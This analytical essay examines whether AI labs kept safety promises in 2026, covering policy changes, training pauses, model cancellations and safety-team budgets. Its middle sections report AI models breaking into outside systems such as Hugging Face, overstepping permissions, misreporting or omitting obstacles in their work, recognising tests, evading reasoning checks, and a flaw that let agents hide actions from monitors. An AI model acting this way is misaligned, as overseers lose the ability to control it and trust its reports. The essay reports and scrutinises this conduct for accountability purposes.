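Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favorably as they studied it. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they think admitting this is better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep. They also value the new risk reports, which cover models that Anthropic uses internally but has not released.

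They compare three options Anthropic had. It could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used its exception later, but then it would have been tempted to claim that its own models added little risk. They prefer the third option, which Anthropic chose. But their objection to the second option also applies to the third, because Anthropic can still justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. The main difference is that its board and the trust must now approve if that argument plays a major role.

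They also have reservations because Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They say it could easily have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They also think the company should campaign harder for regulation if it really believes that being careful alone would put any lab at too great a disadvantage.

### People who were told it was binding

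Some of the angriest critics say Anthropic employees had told them the promise was firm. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it was later tempted to abandon it. He says some also told him that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

Most of these conversations were private, but one example is public. When a critic wrote that the original policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. He has since said he meant only that the text drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. The literal wording of his reply supports this, but a reader in 2023 would reasonably have taken it as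 an assurance that the company would stop at those lines.

Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, largely concedes the point. He prefers the new policy, but says that the company's early text and many of its employees made the commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgement that deserves criticism and includes himself among those at fault. This is strong evidence because he is criticising his own employer and has nothing obvious to gain.

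Thomas also says that many staff could see early discussion of something like the new policy by January 2025. Anthropic published two revisions of the old policy that spring, both of which kept the promise to pause, and did not announce the change until February 2026. So for a year, outsiders were relying on a promise that people inside the company were already thinking of replacing. A company does need to discuss its policies before it changes them, and the board approved this change only shortly before the announcement.

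Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to pause simply because it had said it would. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants it to answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz takes a similar view and gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change instead of quietly breaking its word later. He no longer accepts the word "commitment" for anything in the policy, and says he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

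Under the old policy, a model that reached a threshold could set off an alarm and stop development. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, warned that without such thresholds, danger could rise so gradually that no single moment would prompt anyone to act.

### Conditional promises across the industry

Williams and Freund also feared that other labs would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thinks the change has already "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute's index reports retreats at Google DeepMind and Meta, but it does not show that Anthropic caused them. OpenAI adopted its clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. That clause closely resembles an exception Anthropic had added to its own policy six months before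 OpenAI's clause, so the labs may have been copying each other for some time, or responding to the same competition.

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each made its support conditional on several leading companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

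## When have labs given up sales for safety?

In 2026 Anthropic turned down the US military's terms for using Claude, and OpenAI cancelled a new model shortly before its planned launch. Both companies also interrupted training. Most of these decisions cost them little compared with their revenue because they kept selling their existing models, and some also made commercial sense. No lab has clearly chosen to take a main revenue product off the market for safety reasons.

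### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused the day before the deadline.

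President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The supply-chain designation threatened much more than the contract, because it could stop other military suppliers from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic sued in March, and its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

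Anthropic kept its commitment in this dispute. It had set its limits before the dispute began, and the department was ready to pay and had said in advance what the consequences of refusing would be. The contract was worth at most about $100 million a year, or roughly 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, about the same share as CFCs at DuPont and tobacco at CVS. Refusing threatened far more of Anthropic's other business, though the company still took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

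Refusing also brought some benefits, as Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store within days. But Anthropic could not have counted on that, and it would be reckless to seek publicity by defying a government that can cut a company off from its other customers.

Anthropic had already given up some customers in September 2025, when it stopped selling to majority Chinese-owned companies. Amodei later said this had cost the company several hundred million dollars, which was probably a larger share of its revenue than the military contract. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the figure, and the decision had as much to do with US-China rivalry as with the dangers of the model.

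### Models that only some customers can buy

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not put it on general sale. The model was unusually good at finding unknown flaws in software, so Anthropic offered it to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, to let them fix their own systems before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic gave them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay five times the price of Claude Opus.

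Anthropic wrote in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to restrict Mythos Preview, so the restraint was voluntary and did not fulfill a commitment. The company may also have had little choice, because it was short of computing power that spring and the model was expensive to run. A company that cannot serve everyone loses little revenue by selling to a few large customers at a high price. The restriction mattered for about nine weeks, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June.

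A lab may also restrict a model because a government asks. In June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a preview for a small group of partners because the US government had requested this, according to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI lost some early sales, but it did not restrict the model to keep its own promises.

The limits on GPT-6 Astra are better evidence. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, first to some cybersecurity customers and then to other paying users, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI had rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, so the launch condition in its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) applied. Most customers get a version that refuses to write working attacks on software flaws, and only security professionals OpenAI has approved can use more permissive versions.

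OpenAI reported that with one of those versions, Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Many security firms would presumably pay for that ability. The lost sales are probably small, since OpenAI can approve the largest firms, but this safeguard mostly protects people who will never pay OpenAI for it. That makes it a better sign of sincerity than a safeguard customers want for themselves.

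### Pauses in training

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside systems without permission during tests and training. The most serious case was at the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI paused some model development for two weeks that summer and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

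OpenAI stopped again after another incident on 20 September, this time pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* quotes the company's promise to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that it resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted at most 11 days. By then OpenAI had set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and cut the models off from the internet.

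OpenAI's framework already promised safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, so this pause may have kept a standing commitment. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI has not identified the research model involved, except to tell reporters that it was not GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the promise strictly applied to it.

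OpenAI has since argued for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the essay uses the September pause as an example of a safety decision that put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause itself seems to have done little competitive harm, since it was short and OpenAI's products stayed on sale. The company may have given up more by moving engineers who, in most companies, would have been building products to sell. Greg Brockman said that OpenAI redirected 25% of its production engineers to security around August, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*.

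In a review earlier in 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards. Nobody outside the company has fully checked the repairs, and The Straits Times notes that the two nonprofits had not verified OpenAI's claim.

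Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta, too, had held back a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He was arguing that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had reason to make the delay sound significant. The delay put little of Meta's advertising income at risk.

### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The model was supposed to handle long tasks with less human help. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release the model.

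The model had done worse than its predecessors in two respects. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it sometimes carried on with a task without asking the user's permission, and used outside tools even when that could be unsafe. It also gave testers false accounts of what it had and hadn't done. But it was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks, which they had tended to abandon early, a fault OpenAI calls laziness.

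Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in how persistent an AI agent should be in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. For example, an agent completing a company's accounts might lack permission to open one of the files. A lazy agent would stop too soon, while an overly persistent one would look for another way into the file. Developers who reward an agent mainly for finished work may train it to get around the restriction. A well-behaved agent would explain the problem and ask for access.

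OpenAI still had other models to sell after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, only a week before the cancellation. It also sold smaller GPT-6.1 models. OpenAI planned to find the cause of the cancelled model's problems and use the same base model for later versions.

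OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no limit on how often a model may exceed its instructions or misreport its work. The company's closest earlier promise, made after a 2025 update caused GPT-4o to flatter users, was to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. OpenAI kept that promise when it found such a problem and delayed a launch for which it had a month in mind, giving up at least a few weeks of sales. But Jain referred only to an "extremely high bar" and gave no figure, so outsiders do not know how far short the model fell.

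A model that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product. Business customers would have been the first to suffer, so a lab that cared only about revenue might well have held it back too. In the earlier illustration, the odds that a lab was sincere were three to one if it kept a costly promise. If an insincere lab would have held back a model like this 60% of the time instead of 30%, the odds would be only three to two.

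### Did GPT-6.2 Astra meet the standard?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after cancelling its predecessor. Bloomberg (2026) reported that OpenAI presented the new model as its most capable for complex professional work. GPT-6.2 Astra costs developers 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

The evidence that OpenAI had fixed the two problems is mixed. On most alignment tests, particularly those involving long tasks, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI wrote in its safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the new models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". That closely resembles the dishonesty for which OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", so the company had at least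 looked for such problems before launch.

The results are more encouraging on a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident, which measures whether a model goes beyond what it is authorised to do when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If GPT-6.2 Astra is about as good as GPT-6 Astra, it probably stays within its authorisation more reliably than the cancelled model did.

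GPT-6 Astra is a doubtful benchmark, though. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, which is hard to reconcile with its perfect score on OpenAI's test. OpenAI's guide for developers says that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. This is roughly what GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to do, but the guide doesn't show how often the new model still oversteps.

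The tests are becoming harder to trust. OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could tell when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading checks on its written reasoning. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Mowshowitz therefore argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is falling behind on safety.

OpenAI could largely settle this question by publishing the cancelled model's results next to its replacement's, with the pass mark for each test. Its safety report instead compares the replacement with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. OpenAI announced the day before the launch that METR and Apollo Research would independently evaluate its models. GPT-6.2 Astra probably meets OpenAI's standard on permission, but the company hasn't yet shown that the model meets its standard on honest reporting.

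OpenAI says its safety requirements slow its releases. The effect so far looks modest, since a better version of Astra went on sale 11 weeks after the first.

### Anthropic puts off its next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model. It would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

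Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic is using the pause to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that better protect its model weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable.

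Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and suffered "costly delays". It is unclear which sales it lost as a result, because the company kept releasing updates to its top models, Mythos and Fable, in the same months, according to Scripps News.

Anthropic probably had no obligation to delay training, because in February it dropped its promise to pause. But its policy still promises to delay some "highly capable" models, and since July a doubling in the speed of AI progress has been enough for a model to qualify. A few weeks before Amodei's essay, METR reviewed the company's internal data and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR thought that much of the speed-up came from AI itself.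 However, its estimate covers only one kind of task, and the policy requires a delay only in certain competitive situations. Amodei describes the delay as proactive, so it is best treated as a new decision rather than a commitment kept, though he may have wanted to act before the policy required it.

A six-week delay may be significant. Amodei writes that US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and a six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. But the delay had begun less than a month before he announced it, and Anthropic can make up time at later stages of training.

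### What did restraint cost?

The labs have published almost no figures for the sales they lost by delaying models. The table's rough estimates assume that a new flagship model raises revenue by 20% from launch day, as in the earlier example of a delay at Anthropic. At third-quarter revenue, each week of delay then costs OpenAI about $0.15 billion and Anthropic about $0.26 billion. The estimates also assume that no existing customers leave and that a week's pause in training delays the launch by a week.

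| Case | Earlier promise or fresh decision? | Trigger | Duration | What stayed on sale | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic stops selling to Chinese-owned companies | Fresh decision | National security concerns | Since September 2025 | Claude, for other customers | Several hundred million dollars, according to Amodei |
| Anthropic keeps its limits on military use | Earlier promise | The Pentagon's demand for any lawful use | Since February 2026 | Claude, for other customers | Up to $0.1 billion a year, plus any customers scared off |
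| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Fresh decision | The model's skill at finding software flaws | About nine weeks | Older Claude models | Unknown, and small if computing power was short |
| Anthropic pauses some training | Fresh decision | The summer's incidents | Several weeks | Everything | Unknown |
| OpenAI's August pause | Mostly a fresh decision | The summer's incidents | Two weeks, longer for one large run | Everything | Up to $0.3 billion |
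| OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's cyber features | Earlier promise | The Critical rating | Since September 2026 | Astra without those features | Unknown, probably small |
| OpenAI's September pause | Possibly an earlier promise | Another incident | 11 days at most | Existing models | Up to $0.2 billion |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Earlier promise, loosely worded | Failed tests of permission and honesty | Up to seven weeks | GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna | $0.4 billion to $1 billion |
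| Meta delays a Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security concerns | Unknown | Meta's apps and advertising | Probably very small |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Fresh decision | A higher safety standard | At least six weeks | Existing Claude models | $1.6 billion or more |

The range for GPT-6.1 Astra depends on whether OpenAI would have launched it on the first or the last day of October. Even the lower figure may be too high, because a 20% rise in revenue seems optimistic for an update to a model less than a month old. OpenAI's annualised revenue also did not visibly jump in the two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra came out. But two weeks is a short time for businesses to change what they buy, and the estimate leaves out any customers OpenAI may have lost to rivals in October.

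### Other reasons to hold back

OpenAI was under heavy legal and political pressure when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June and wanted a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. A Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due that week. The next day, AI executives were to meet President Trump, and Altman was to speak at OpenAI's annual developer conference. The timing gave OpenAI a reason to look responsible and made it especially risky to launch a model that ignored its instructions.

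This pressure probably affected the decision, but it doesn't explain the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over its handling of experimental models, and OpenAI launched the new model the next day. Fear of the courts would have given the company at least as much reason to wait in November as in September, so the test results seem to have made some difference.

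A shortage of computing power could explain the restrictions on Mythos Preview, but it explains GPT-6.1 Astra poorly, because OpenAI kept launching other models and then sold the replacement at a lower price. A shortage might also have contributed to Anthropic's pretraining delay. The company is setting up more secure computing systems, and a lab whose new systems were running late could call the wait a safety measure. Amodei has at least named the originally planned month, which is more than labs usually disclose about their training plans.

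Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share offering and announced the delay 11 days after trading began, so it did not use the delay to help sell the shares. Investors don't seem to have minded, as the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. They may have risen for other reasons, and one day's trading shows little about what the delay will cost. But Amodei now has some evidence that he can announce a delay without the share price collapsing, which should make the next one easier.

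OpenAI has postponed its share offering until 2027, citing safety, but the delay doesn't reduce its product sales. Flat annualised revenue also made it a poor time to go public. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was meanwhile raising private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

### Has any lab withdrawn a main revenue product?

xAI came under pressure to withdraw Grok's image tools in January 2026, after people had used them to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. On 9 January the company limited image generation on the social network X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool there, but it also turned the tool into a reason to subscribe. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

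By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British media regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation. xAI gave up one feature under threat of losing whole markets and kept selling Grok, so this case is more like Boeing's grounding than like a lab keeping a safety commitment.

GPT-4o was a main revenue product for much of its life, but OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT only after nearly everyone had stopped using it. The best remaining candidate is Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from June until early July 2026. Both were new, advanced models that customers were already paying for.

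Whether Anthropic's suspension of its models counts as giving up sales for safety depends on who decided it. Anthropic reworked the models' safeguards before restoring them, but it would have had to do that whether it suspended them by choice or on a government's orders. Official pressure is quite possible, since the US government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 in the same month. If Anthropic chose the suspension itself, it is the only lab known to have pulled a best-selling type of product at the height of demand, though only for a few weeks. If a government ordered the suspension, it is evidence that governments can stop sales, not that Anthropic kept its word.

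## Do separate teams and protected budgets work?

Separate teams with their own budgets have often helped established companies launch new products, but they have done much less for safety at OpenAI, whose record is the best documented. A new product's team can eventually fund itself from sales, while a safety team always needs the parent company's money, and its work matters only if it changes what the company launches.

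### The standard remedy for cannibalisation

Christensen recommended putting a successor product in a separate organisation with its own budget, customers and targets, so that ordinary budgeting wouldn't deprive it of resources, as had happened at Seagate. A $1 million order hardly matters to a company with a billion dollars in sales, but it can pay the staff of a 20-person unit. If the unit has only one product, its managers also can't move engineers to a more profitable one.

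In 1984, several employees of the disk drive maker Quantum wanted to leave and build a thin 3.5-inch drive for personal computers, so Quantum funded the venture as a separate company and kept 80% of it. By 1987, sales of Quantum's older drives had largely disappeared. Quantum bought the other 20%, closed most of its original business and put the new company's executives in charge.

A separate unit may also weaken the replacement effect, since managers who answer only for the new product have no reason to count lost sales of the old one. When Igami's simulation split each incumbent in two, about half of the delay disappeared. But the parent company's executives still answer for those lost sales, and they can close the unit or cut its budget, so Christensen's remedy depends on their support.

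### A comparison of 35 attempts

*The Ambidextrous Organization* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2004) compared 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries. It defines an ambidextrous organisation as one that keeps the new unit separate from the old business but closely tied to the company's senior executives.

| Structure | How it works | Attempts | Share that reached their goals |
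|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Existing departments do the work | 7 | 25% |
| Cross-functional team | Staff from several departments work outside the usual hierarchy | 9 | None |
| Unsupported team | An independent unit works without ties to senior management | 4 | None |
| Ambidextrous | An independent unit works under the existing senior management | 15 | Over 90% |

The 25% must be approximate, because a quarter of seven is not a whole number. Even so, the difference between about 14 successes in 15 attempts and one or two in the other 20 is too large to explain by chance.

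But executives who set up a separate unit and include its leader in their decisions probably already want the new product to succeed, which would help under any structure. Projects that changed structure offer a better comparison, because the company and the product stayed the same. Seven of the eight that switched to the ambidextrous structure did substantially better afterwards, and two of the three that abandoned it did substantially worse. However, companies tend to reorganise when things are going badly, so some of the eight might have recovered anyway. The definition of success was also generous, since a project could qualify if the company made practical use of what it had learned.

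When the new product directly replaced an existing one, ordinary departments did as well as ambidextrous units. That fits the AI labs, which replace their own models every few months without a separate unit.

### How separate units fail

USA Today made its news website a separate unit in 1995, on a different floor from the newspaper and with staff hired from outside. The unit's head, Lorraine Cichowski, sat on the publisher's executive team. But her colleagues saw the website as a competitor and had little reason to help it. The newspaper kept using most of the available capital, while the website ran short of cash and lost talented staff.

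Cichowski wanted to separate the website completely. The publisher, Tom Curley, wanted closer ties, and in 2000 he replaced her with an executive who supported them. The heads of the website, the newspaper and a new television service began meeting every day, and Curley tied executives' bonuses to growth across all three. He also dismissed 40% of his executive team. At Ciba Vision, a maker of contact lenses, the president cancelled dozens of small projects on conventional lenses to pay for six that were more radical, and asked some executives who resisted to leave. At both companies, the new units got their resources only after the top executive had overruled or removed colleagues.

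A unit can also succeed without changing its parent company. *The Other Disruption* (2017) observes that companies often cannot move a new technology from an autonomous unit into their main operations, because they would have to change how they make and distribute their products.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. The team had some of the features Christensen recommended, including its own long-term goal and a publicly announced budget of computing power. OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team's leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board, and Jan Leike, an experienced safety researcher.

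The team never got close to 20% of OpenAI's computing power, according to six people familiar with its work cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). OpenAI set the team's share in the same quarterly budget as everyone else's. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but executives routinely refused this team's requests. Vice president of research Bob McGrew delivered the refusals, and chief technology officer Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

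Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the 20% in the fourth. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total computing power had then doubled every year, even the most generous of these readings would have required only 10% of it after one year and little more than 1% after four.

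The New Yorker reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team actually received about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. OpenAI might have planned to provide most of the total in the fourth year, but it closed the team after ten months.

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure on 14 May 2024, and Leike resigned within hours. Three days later, Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Palazzolo reports in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* that he also complained that the team had too little say over the company's work. Leike ended his resignation posts by telling OpenAI's staff that he was counting on them to change its culture (Goldman, 2024). OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 members that it was disbanding the group and giving them other jobs in the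 company.

Internal politics, as well as commercial pressure, may explain the team's shortage of computing power. In November 2023 Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, but Altman soon returned. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team found it harder to get computing power after that, because it had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said that the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, Superalignment suffered partly because its sponsor lost a power struggle, and the public promise did little to protect the team.

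Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike that the company needed rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". They emphasized testing models under development more than theories about future ones. This is a reasonable view of how to do safety research, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had promised the computing power.

On 1 August 2024 Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company, and presented this as its pledge from a year earlier. But the 2023 promise was for research on controlling superintelligent systems. Under the new wording OpenAI could also count routine work, such as blocking misuse of ChatGPT. OpenAI very probably broke the original promise. The evidence includes six anonymous but consistent accounts and a public statement by one of the team's leaders.

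### OpenAI's later safety teams

Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on the long-term safety of advanced AI had left by August 2024. The estimate came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI because he no longer trusted its leadership. OpenAI kept reorganising the teams that remained.

| Team | Its job | When it ended | What happened to the work |
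|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling superintelligent AI | May 2024 | OpenAI folded it into wider research |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for much more capable AI | October 2024 | OpenAI spread it across other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's stated mission to benefit humanity | Early 2026 | OpenAI moved its seven staff to other teams |
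| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks and designing safeguards | July 2026, though OpenAI disputes this | Leaders for each kind of risk report to the head of safety |

These teams did different jobs, and losing one did not always weaken OpenAI's controls on launches. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". His team existed to promote OpenAI's mission, so closing it probably affected launches less than changes to Preparedness did.

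In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told staff he was leaving. OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who took a new post covering both research and safety, and made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the change would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

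The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) gives both accounts, which differ less than the headlines did. In both, separate leaders cover biological risks and cybersecurity. OpenAI says that those leaders, and another for AI that improves itself, report to Jain. Constantin's original article argued that no single team could now see all the risks together, though Jain presumably can.

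Chen's argument deserves some weight, because O'Reilly and Tushman found that isolated units did badly, and a safety team that sees a model only in the week before release can do little except object. But when one executive runs both research and safety, she may settle a conflict between them before anyone more senior hears of it. With a separate head of safety, the chief executive would at least hear the dispute, even if safety lost.

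The new structure has stopped at least one launch. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra two months after the reorganisation, and Jain explained the decision in public. The company was under heavy legal and political pressure at the time, so the cancellation is only modest support for Chen's view.

### Dismissals and a resignation

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. Balesni says the company told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He denies leaking intellectual property.

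OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company referred to a breach of trust "beyond what’s outlined in the letter they published" but did not describe it. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before the company's short-term interests.

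Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle confidential material, and it often has legal reasons to say little afterwards. But staff who don't know why the three researchers were fired may decide it is safest to stop talking to outside evaluators. The three had asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor how its models reason, and keep dialogue with outside researchers open. OpenAI said it agreed with all of this, but Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that it would have said so whether or not it meant it. He thinks an early test will be whether OpenAI writes clear rules on how staff may work with outside groups, which the three also requested.

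Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. So far it has not. In November, OpenAI named METR as one of two organisations that would independently evaluate its models.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's system cards, resigned later in October. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote that OpenAI wasn't taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done both in the previous two months, but the reply doesn't address his complaint about the pace of work between pauses.

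Resignations are hard to interpret as evidence. People who are satisfied with a company's safety work rarely publish essays about it, and rivals were competing hard to hire experienced researchers. Robinson's account is stronger evidence than most because his job let him see how the company tested each major launch.

### What have other labs done?

Within two weeks of Leike's resignation, Anthropic hired him to lead similar research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-founder, has also been its Responsible Scaling Officer since October 2024. He therefore has the influence that Superalignment lost when Sutskever left, but he also owns part of the company whose launches he might have to delay.

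Late in 2026 Anthropic began moving technical staff to safety and security work while it delayed training its next model. OpenAI had redirected 25% of its production engineers to security a few months earlier. Such transfers take engineers away from building products the company could sell, and they can work quickly because the staff already know the company's systems. They are a better sign of effort than a new team with an impressive name. But the executives who order a transfer can reverse it once the emergency is over.

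Google has mostly chosen integration over separate teams. In April 2024 it moved its responsible-AI researchers into Google DeepMind to put them closer to the people building its models. That August, the leaders of DeepMind's team for the safety of highly capable AI wrote that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Growth in staff shows that a team is getting resources, but it is little evidence of whether anyone listens when the team objects to a launch.

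Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products, saying this would help them influence the technology. In May 2025, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews of product changes. Previously, reviewers had to approve a change before it reached users. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and have people handle new or complicated ones. The plan suggests that a company tends to see a working launch veto as a delay it can remove through engineering.

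### Why the remedy transfers badly

Quantum's new drive company grew until it could take over its parent. A safety team cannot do this because it has no customers. It also has little to show when its work succeeds, so it has to ask for money again in the next budget. Suppose there is a 5% chance at each quarterly review that executives will divert the team's computing power to something more urgent. The team would then have a 44% chance of keeping its full computing budget through all 16 reviews in four years.

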